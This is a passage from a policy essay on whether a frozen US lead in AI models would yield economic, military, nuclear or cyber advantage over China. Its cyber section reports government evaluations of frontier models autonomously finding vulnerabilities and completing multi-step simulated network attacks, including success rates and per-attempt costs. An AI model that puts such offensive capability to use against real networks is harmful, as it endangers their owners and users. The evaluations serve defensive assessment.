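| Frozen gap | Leader grows two points faster | 22% after 10 years, 81% after 30 |

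The 50% figure comes from 2^(7/12), which is about 1.5, and assumes that the follower's economy does not grow in the meantime. If the follower took 14 months to catch up and got nothing from AI until then, the leader would end up about 2% ahead in the first row and 125% ahead in the third. These figures overstate the effect, since the follower's AI would be improving during those 14 months.

Yearly doubling comes from Plan A, a scenario in which, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, GDP grows by about 85% in 2032–33 even though the two governments have slowed AI down. Countries agree to cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting computing power, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. The American lead might be worth less than 50% in Plan A, however, because AI research is opened up from 2029, giving other countries several years to catch up before growth becomes that fast.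 The 50% figure applies better to a freeze that both sides sign late, when AI can already do most work.

Most economists expect much smaller effects. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists forecasts from 2023 that AI would add 1.5 or 2.8 percentage points to yearly growth. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic's research institute, estimate that AI would add less than half a point by 2030 if it changes the economy only modestly. In their extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows 15% a year.

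For a frozen gap, half a point seems more plausible than two. The follower would have AI too, only slightly worse, so the difference in their growth should be a fraction of what AI adds to either country. A two-point difference would be easier to believe if the ceiling left the countries with different kinds of AI. In another RAND model, an economy that uses AI agents, which carry out whole jobs on their own, grows 3.8 points faster on average than one that limits itself to AI tools, and is nearly four times larger by 2045. (A steady 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after 20 years, so a few very fast runs presumably raise the average.) But both countries already have agents, so a freeze at or near the present level would not divide them this way.

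### The case that adoption matters more than invention

All of this assumes that the country with better models also gets more out of them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that invented general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, often weren't the ones that gained the most from them. These technologies are useful in almost every industry but take decades to spread. In his account, economic leadership goes to the country that adopts them most widely, which depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on having the best laboratories.

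Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States pulled ahead economically by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across its whole manufacturing sector. In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many observers expected Japan to become the leading economy. It didn't, and Ding attributes this to American businesses using computers much more broadly.

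Differences in adoption speed could matter more than a seven-month lead. Suppose frozen AI eventually raises output by 20% in both countries. If both take ten years to adopt it and one starts seven months late, the late starter is never more than about 1% behind. If they start together but one takes fifteen years instead of ten, the slower country is about 6% behind in the tenth year. Both gaps eventually close, but the gap from slow adoption is about five times as big at its largest, and the slow adopter could easily be the country with the better models.

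Asia Society thinks this is happening now, with American companies chasing superintelligence while Chinese ones deploy "good enough" AI at scale. China also has an advantage in some areas where a country might reinvest its gains. It accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots and builds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. The essay on Sytsma's report notes that China could gain an economic advantage through deployment and infrastructure without having the best models.

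The adoption data are less clear. On the one measure that covers both countries, 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI tools in the first half of 2025, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). China probably had more users in total, because its working-age population is more than four times as large. Microsoft made these estimates mainly from data on Windows computers, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that they are less certain for parts of China. By the second quarter of 2026 the American share had risen to 33.0%, but this ranked only 21st in the world, according to IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news story on Microsoft's later figures.

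Surveys of businesses make China look stronger. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 81% of Chinese enterprises had AI agents in their technology departments, against 69% worldwide. In another survey it cites, 97.5% of Chinese professionals used AI at least weekly. Xinhua is a state news agency, and an online recruitment company helped organize the second survey, whose respondents may well use more AI than most workers. The nearest American figure comes from *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), which reports that 55.9% of the US businesses in one payment company's data paid for an AI product in September. The comparison doesn't show which country is ahead, since a business can use free AI without paying, or pay for AI and hardly use it.

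Using AI also doesn't guarantee economic gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. AI has improved a good deal since the survey, so that forecast may prove too low. Even so, the survey suggests that in early 2026 most of the possible gain from existing models was yet to come, and a freeze would leave both countries free to pursue it.

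Ding's theory doesn't necessarily favor China, since he has argued elsewhere that China is considerably worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. The historical cases may also be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. A factory owner in 1900 had to find engineers who understood electric motors, whereas an AI agent can help install itself.

### Do better models win the market?

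The main reply to the adoption argument is that people adopt AI faster when it works better, so the leader in models should tend to become the leader in use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) has some evidence for this. South Korean adoption rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models, and rose again from 30.7% to 37.1% in early 2026. Japan's adoption grew more than three times as fast as the world average that quarter, and Microsoft again points to better performance in the local language, along with new government policies.

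These cases suggest that a model can become useful to many more people once it crosses a threshold. They provide less evidence about the small difference that a frozen gap would usually preserve, between two models already past the threshold. Such a difference would matter mainly in long, difficult projects, where customers might pay much more for the better model.

Price can also outweigh quality. Asia Society reports that Chinese models released in early 2026 came within a few percent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. American companies do much better with consumers. In May, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had about 84% of the market for AI assistants, and DeepSeek had under 5%, according to Sensor Tower data in IT之家's *数据机构*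 (2026).

A large market share could matter after a freeze, because it would bring in revenue for more chips and might lock customers in. The same figures give some reason to doubt the lock-in, since ChatGPT had more than half of the market until January and then lost part of it as users tried Gemini and Claude. If customers switch that easily between American assistants, a leader under a common ceiling would probably lose some of them once Chinese models were equally good. Politics would limit the losses on both sides. Microsoft (2026) found DeepSeek strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and gaining in Africa with help from partners such as Huawei. Few American government offices are likely to adopt it, however good it is.

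### Equal models in unequal numbers

A common ceiling would make the two countries' models equal, but the United States would still have roughly seven times as much computing capacity to run them on.

How much a sevenfold advantage in AI labor matters depends again on the height of the ceiling. If two countries have equal human workforces and the follower's AI does 1% as much work as its people, the leader's AI does 7% as much, giving the leader only about 6% more total labor. If the follower's AI does as much work as its people, the leader's AI does seven times as much, giving the leader four times as much total labor. In Sytsma's main model, output rises in proportion to labor once investment has adjusted. China's larger population would offset some of the leader's advantage, but less as AI took over more of the work.

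"Parity" in models could therefore leave China far behind at an expert-level ceiling, and Chinese negotiators would presumably want the agreement to cover quantities too. Plan A partly does this. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary that quotes the scenario, participating countries limit growth in their robot and chip production to fourfold a year, and the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalent chips. But equal growth limits would preserve a seven-to-one advantage. Even if the leader's stock grew only threefold a year while the follower's grew fourfold, the follower would need almost seven years to catch up. According to the commentary, the caps will probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. At an expert-level ceiling, they would probably also affect the economic outcome more than the seven-month lead in models.

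## Would a frozen lead decide a war or a crisis?

An economic lead takes years to matter, but a military lead might decide a war within weeks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes the boldest case for this in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that did much to spread the idea of an AI race with China. He starts from the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had at most about as many troops and tanks, although attackers normally want three to five times as many against a dug-in defender. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

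Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists, each smarter than any human scientist, who could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. A state one to three years ahead would then have the kind of advantage the coalition had over Iraq. If AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

### What a ceiling takes out of the argument

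If weapons improved ten times as fast as usual, making a century of progress in a decade, a seven-month lead would be worth about six years of ordinary progress. For a seven-month lead to be worth 20 years, weapons research would have to run about 34 times as fast as usual. For a three-month lead, it would have to run 80 times as fast. It is hard to see what could speed up research that much except superintelligence, which a capability ceiling would forbid.

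More of the argument would hold under an expert-level ceiling. Millions of AIs as able as the most gifted people could still design weapons, unless the agreement banned that too, and Aschenbrenner thinks a decisive advantage requires nothing "godlike". If the permitted AI made weapons research ten times as fast, and the follower needed 14 months to catch up under a common ceiling, the leader could gain at most about 12 years' worth of progress. It would gain less in practice, because the follower's AI would also be improving.

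The leader's larger stock of chips could matter more than its head start. If weapons research depended on computing power in the way that AI research does in Gan's model, the follower's research would run at about 37% of the leader's pace. With the leader working at ten times the ordinary pace, the gap would widen by about six years' worth of progress every year and pass 20 years in a little over three. This probably overstates the leader's advantage, since new weapons also need prototypes, test ranges and factories, and more chips do little to speed those up. But it suggests that, at an expert-level ceiling, the Gulf War argument depends mainly on the leader having more chips. The argument is much weaker at a present-level ceiling, where AI cannot yet do research dependably.

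### How much did technology decide in 1991?

The Gulf War may not support Aschenbrenner's argument. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, asked why the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory. If better tanks were the reason, units with older ones should have suffered more. Yet the US Marines, who mostly used tanks from the 1960s, lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its advanced M1A1s. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, M1A1 units almost always lost to a well-trained American force playing an enemy with T-72s, the Soviet-designed tanks that Iraq's best divisions used.

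Biddle argues that the new technology let skilled attackers punish mistakes far more severely than before, and that the Iraqis made many. Even the elite Republican Guard piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The piles were visible from thousands of meters away and barely slowed a shell. Its outposts also failed to warn of the American approach. As a result, many crews were probably outside their tanks when the shooting began, and some ran for air-raid shelters.

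Analysts tested this on the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed a Republican Guard brigade and lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire. They recreated the battle in a computer simulation and reran it with the Iraqi mistakes corrected or the American advantages removed.

| Change to the simulated battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive warning | Almost 50 |
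| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive warning but do not dig in | About 2 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but US tanks lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but the US lacks thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but the US formation is strung out | More than 25 |

The 50 vehicles were more than 70% of the American force, and Iraqi losses in that run fell from 86 to about 30. Biddle concludes that advanced weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little between equally skilled ones. Correcting only one of the two mistakes hardly helped the Iraqis in the simulation, so a defender has to be nearly perfect against a technologically superior attacker.

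Daryl Press, a critic of Biddle, argued that either technology or skill alone would have been enough for a lopsided win. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) replies that Press explained a one-sided victory, which is easier to explain than historically low losses. Press's question is still more useful for judging a frozen lead, since a state can win decisively without record-low casualties. The simulation gives some reason to doubt his answer, because an attacker that loses 70% of its vehicles to destroy 30 of the enemy's has not won decisively, but it covered only one battle, in a desert.

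Biddle's argument applies less clearly to AI, because AI could supply skill as well as technology. A fairly simple program could have noticed that the Iraqi outposts had gone silent and raised the alarm. A follower three to seven months behind would probably have models good enough to prevent elementary mistakes, which would leave the leader less to exploit with its slightly better models. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how many mistakes its forces would make without such models.

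Winning battles is also far less than a decisive strategic advantage. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. China is much closer to the United States in strength than any of those opponents were.

### From a model to a fielded force

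A better model does not make an army stronger until people put what it produces to use. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Somebody still has to make a thousand small decisions to build the factories. The armed forces then face thousands more before they can use the swarms in combat. Officers have to connect them to existing sensors and radios, work out tactics and retrain their units, and different parts of the organization will want different things.

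A lack of data can be a further obstacle. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) gives the example of a system that detects nuclear missile launches. Its developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there is no large record of real ones, and they could not be sure how it would behave in an actual attack.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz proposes adoption-capacity theory to explain why some militaries manage such changes and others don't. According to the theory, a state needs enough money to buy or build the new technology and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. The money is easier to find when the technology has a commercial market. The organizational change is harder when the innovation alters what a service sees as its main job or threatens the status of an elite such as fighter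 pilots.

The inventor of a military technology can lose its advantage to countries that use it better. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, so it first thought of the carrier's planes as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies instead used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare.

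The theory's predictions for AI depend on how it is used. Software that sorts vacation photos is much like the software that the US military's Project Maven was developing to label drone video. Where civilian and military uses are this similar, Horowitz expects AI to spread quickly and first movers to gain little. If the most important military systems come from secret defense research, rivals will find them harder to imitate and first movers will gain more. Today's frontier models are commercial products, so a lead in models alone should bring only a modest military advantage, while the military systems built around them would bring a larger one.

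A freeze would also give slow adopters time. Horowitz (2026) describes a common cycle in which users trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, before their expectations match what it can do. If models stopped improving, armies on both sides could learn what the models were good for, and the follower could study the leader's mistakes. Like the Royal Navy, the United States could then have the better invention but the less effective force.

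### Weapons are harder to copy than models

Adoption-capacity theory suggests that a military lead based on commercial technology will fade. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that a lead in advanced weapons is more durable, because modern weapons are so complex that the difficulty of copying them has offset the effects of globalization and better communications. Germany could build battleships comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought* before the First World War, whereas a century later China was struggling to match American stealth fighters.

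Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit: engineers and technicians learn it from experience and could not easily write it down. An article in War on the Rocks quotes former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A frontier model, by contrast, can be stolen as a file.

If Gilli and Gilli are right, weapons designed with AI could preserve an advantage after the lead in models had gone. A leader that used a seven-month head start to finish a new missile might keep the missile to itself for ten years. But major weapons take years to develop and produce, so a lead of seven months, or even a catch-up time of 18 months, would more likely bring new software for existing weapons than new weapons.

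The argument is also weaker at an expert-level ceiling. Gilli and Gilli wrote before anyone had AI that could do engineering, and a million expert-level AI engineers might rediscover much tacit knowledge by trial and error. The AI engineers would still need factories to practice in, and China's advantage in industrial robots and electricity would help it provide them. Fearon suspects that the most important military gains from advanced AI will go to whoever uses it to make a much more efficient defense industry, and this depends partly on how well a government can organize one.

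### What current wars suggest

Drone warfare is the closest thing to a test so far. Fearon credits early adoption of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russia. In 2025, Ukraine also smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields with them. A weaker state that adopts a technology early can evidently do serious damage to a stronger one.

But the advantage has been hard to keep. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, report that both Russia and Ukraine now use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Neither account separates the contribution of AI from that of large numbers of cheap drones, so the war provides little evidence about the value of a slightly better model. The two armies did, however, reach similar capabilities during the fighting, although neither country is a leader in frontier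 AI.

The American government is acting as if speed matters a great deal. Arbel and Tokson quote the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to build AI into a variety of systems and said that "speed wins". Such an order could narrow the gap between what American models can do and how the armed forces use them, but officers still have to carry it out.

Fearon expects AI on the battlefield to favor defenders if both sides have it. Attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, and better surveillance and targeting make that more dangerous. If Fearon is right, a small lead would be more useful for holding ground than for conquering it.

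### Could AI take away a rival's nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test for any claim that a lead would be decisive. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it could destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating an army. For this it needs only a secure second strike, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Fearon compares a crisis between two states with this ability to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can prevail over the side with the better army.

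AI would have to stop this second strike to make a leader dominant. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways an attacker could do this: destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever missiles the rival fired back.

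To destroy all the weapons, the attacker must find the defender's missile submarines. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. The defender could respond with jamming or with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Tom Stefanick, whom Winter-Levy cites, concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

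China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks, which AI is better suited to finding. The trucks appear in parades, so developers have pictures to train on, and the United States collects more satellite data than its analysts can examine. But a follower could hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, or move the real ones at night and under cloud. These countermeasures are cheap and don't require equally good AI.

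The attacker's main difficulty is that it has to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once. Suppose the rival has six submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys everything only about 27% of the time. If better AI halved the chance of missing each target, this would rise to about 50%, and any surviving weapons could still be used against the attacker's cities. According to Winter-Levy, one surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also could not rehearse the operation, so it would have little reason to trust its estimates.

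Missile defense could intercept some of the surviving missiles. Aschenbrenner is optimistic about it, citing an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. Winter-Levy thinks defending the whole United States against Russia or China is vastly harder than protecting a small country from shorter-range weapons. Long-range missiles travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, arrive within 30 minutes and can release decoys. The United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop other weapons, such as Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, or bombs smuggled in ahead of time.

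Attacks on communications are the most uncertain of these possibilities because they depend on cyber operations. Nuclear states have also prepared for them. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister in case a strike destroys the government. According to a reply to Aschenbrenner in Lawfare, the first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and missiles can deliver warheads using 1950s technology, which would leave a hacker little to attack.

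Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, though they expect efforts to preserve it to cause an arms race. Lalwani makes an exception for a takeoff so fast that rivals have no time to respond. A capability ceiling would prevent such a takeoff if it held. Defenders would then have years to add decoys and submarines, even if the leader kept a small advantage in models.

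### What if weapons became ten times cheaper?

Pimpale (2026) makes the best argument against this conclusion in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which is that a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it would cost too much. If AI could do most engineering work, it might cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford thousands of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to catch any surviving missiles. This would be possible even under an expert-level ceiling.

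Pimpale's central measure is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other side spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. Reversing that ratio would require a $100,000 interceptor, a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two sides' costs equal.

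A tenfold fall in costs is itself a lot to expect. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending and administration 21–22%. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest would have to come from components and manufacturing. Pimpale gives some reason to think it could, since a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Testing and physical labor would presumably be harder to make cheaper.

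The more serious problem for a frozen lead is that Pimpale holds the follower's costs constant, although they would also fall under a common ceiling. If AI cut the leader's costs tenfold and the follower's eightfold, an interceptor would cost $1 million and a missile $125,000, so an interceptor would still cost eight times as much as a missile. The leader could reverse the ratio only if its AI cut costs by more than ten times as much as the follower's did. A few months' difference in models would not normally achieve this, but it might if the ceiling fell where the leader's systems could run an engineering project from start to finish and the follower's could not, and the agreement then preserved that difference.

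A lead could still make a crisis more dangerous without making a first strike possible. Horowitz (2026) expects states that doubt their second strike to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces, for example by relying on automated warning. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alert a malfunction. A country that feared a sudden strike might leave less time for that kind of judgment, or remove the officer altogether. Verified limits on AI might partly reassure the follower, but it would also want to know how many satellites and interceptors the leader was building.

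### No finish line, but perhaps a window

Arbel and Tokson think people who want to win the AI race misunderstand what a lead can do. They see "only minimal rewards" for being temporarily ahead. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but military competition in AI has no such end. New weapons spread to other states that can afford them, and AI spreads faster because developers can copy it. To make a lead last, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten the rival with annihilation.

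A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes nearly the opposite view: the first state to reach artificial general intelligence would gain an almost endless monopoly, which would be fatal to the loser and end mutual deterrence. The two positions conflict less under a ceiling, since the monopoly depends on a breakthrough that the agreement would forbid. Arbel and Tokson's account fits the capabilities that would still be allowed much better, though they acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, where success depends on factories and tacit knowledge.

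The best reply to them is that a state may need its lead only once. The US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines from about the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the Soviets were slow to make them quieter. That advantage was temporary and never enough for a disarming strike, but it would have mattered in a war fought during those years. Fearon allows that the first state to use AI well on the battlefield might gain a similar advantage, seizing territory that a nuclear-armed opponent considers less than vital or preventing an opponent from seizing it.

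Taiwan is the obvious case. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack that opens with AI-guided strikes on American forces in the western Pacific, which Chinese missiles already threaten. The United States leads in models, but it would be defending, so China would choose the date. Under a common ceiling, China could wait until its models had caught up. The American lead might then delay an attack by up to a year and a half, plus the time Chinese forces needed to put the new models to use. If the agreement instead kept the gap in place, the lead might go on deterring an attack for years.

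A frozen lead would probably be a modest deterrent even then. Better models could help American commanders find targets and plan strikes, but they wouldn't replace missiles and ships that China had destroyed. Fearon thinks the United States and its partners could protect their missiles much better with current technology, by moving them onto submarines, trucks and bombers that are hard to find. That would take money and several years of production, and the forces would need to be in place before a crisis began.

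## What would a frozen lead give in cyber operations and intelligence?

New weapons take years to build, but an attacker can use a newly found software flaw the same day. Many intrusions begin with such a flaw, called a vulnerability, which lets an outsider do something the program's makers never intended. The attacker writes code to take advantage of it, called an exploit, and the makers eventually issue a patch to repair it. A better model can find the vulnerability first. The patch closes the way in, but it doesn't remove an intruder who has already entered and prepared another way back. A few months' lead could therefore produce access that lasts for years.

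According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could widen the differences between states "overnight", although China will develop comparable ones. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure.

### What Claude Mythos could do

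Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, nearly all of them without human guidance. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and affected OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in a line of code in video software, though automated tools had run that line five million times.

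Defenders got the model first. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, but at least publicly, the United States spent the first months of this lead mostly on repairing software.

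The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. AISI also ran it on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network on which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version did so in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

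The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones because nobody was defending it and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, and says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests and puts Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). Most of those tests measure how well a model writes exploits, and the evidence for a leap in finding vulnerabilities is weaker. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models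 might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

### How soon others could do the same

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about as good as an early version of Mythos Preview, though Epoch AI thinks the Mythos version that partners received was much better at writing exploits. By late July, four publicly available closed models had completed The Last Ones, as had Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on July 16, 100 days after the Mythos announcement. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. The table draws on their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and AISI's earlier results.

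| Model | Attempts that completed The Last Ones | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2, Chinese (June) | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3, Chinese (July) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best American models by late July | 6 or 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

A follower can partly make up for an unreliable model by trying more often. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the best American models. Attempts are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run on this network at about $85 for two Claude models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and just over $1 for a DeepSeek model. On a real network, though, each failure would give the defenders a chance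 to notice. A small lead in quality should therefore matter most against well-guarded targets, which are often the ones an intelligence service cares about.

Repetition also doesn't help with tasks that a model cannot do at all. In a test on 41 vulnerabilities in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any code. The best American models reached it for an average of 20.

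The Chinese developer Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Z.ai says the model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

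GLM-5.3 did less well in tests by the security firm Irregular, where it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. It can apparently do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, though probably less dependably.

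While both countries were free to train new models, the American head start in this kind of work lasted four to five months. A common ceiling set at the level of Mythos Preview would have let China close the gap in much the same way. An agreement to freeze the gap, signed in April 2026, would have forbidden GLM-5.3, and American companies might have kept the only models of this kind for as long as the agreement lasted.

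### How long does access last?

After the follower's models catch up, the leader may still have access to networks it entered earlier. Suppose it has access to 100 valuable networks at that point and gains no more. If defenders remove half of the remaining intrusions each year, 25 are left after two years and about three after five. If defenders need five years to remove half, 76 are left after two years and 50 after five. If they need only a month, almost none are left after one year.

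How often intrusions last is hard to know, because the ones that last longest are those nobody has found. But American agencies said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The group began before today's AI models existed, so lasting access does not require a lead in AI.

Better AI should also help defenders find intruders. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, American defenders use advanced models to stop Chinese hackers from gaining and keeping footholds. China could do the same once its own models reached the ceiling. It would have a strong reason to start with its most sensitive networks, so the leader would probably lose its most valuable access first.

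The leader would also keep whatever it had copied. A stolen password is useless once someone changes it, but a submarine design might stay useful for 20 years. A few such long-lived secrets, stolen during a seven-month lead, could be worth more than all the access the leader had gained. Getting them would depend a good deal on luck and on what the follower had left exposed.

### Do the flaws run out?

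If models stop improving, each program contains a limited number of vulnerabilities that a model at the ceiling can find at a reasonable cost. Defenders with such models can find and repair them, and new ones appear only as programmers write new code. In a steady state, the number open to attack equals the number that appear each month times the average number of months each stays unrepaired. If 100 appear each month, 600 are open at any moment when repairs take six months, and about 23 when repairs take a week. Without a ceiling, each better model finds old flaws that its predecessors missed, and the number open to attack rises again.

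The best evidence that flaws can run out comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in the code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools.

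Most software has had much less attention than curl. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. A model can also find more when its user gives it more computing power. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview's results were still improving with more computation when it reached the limit on computation. A ceiling on models wouldn't stop users from running them with more computation, so the United States, with about seven times China's computing capacity, could go on finding flaws that China lacked the capacity to look for, even with identical models.

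The leader can't easily keep the benefits of fixing software flaws to itself, because people in both countries use much of the same software. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, Chinese users get the fix too. An American agency that wants to exploit the flaw instead has to keep it secret, which leaves American users exposed.

The risk of that secrecy depends on the follower's models. Under a common ceiling, China would soon have a fair chance of finding the same flaw, so the United States would have more reason to repair it. If the gap were frozen instead, the United States could more safely keep secret the flaws that only its own models can find, though there may not be many of these. According to Epoch AI, the security startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognizing a flaw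 is presumably easier than finding it unprompted, so this only weakly suggests that China's models would find the flaws the United States kept secret.

### How fast do repairs arrive?

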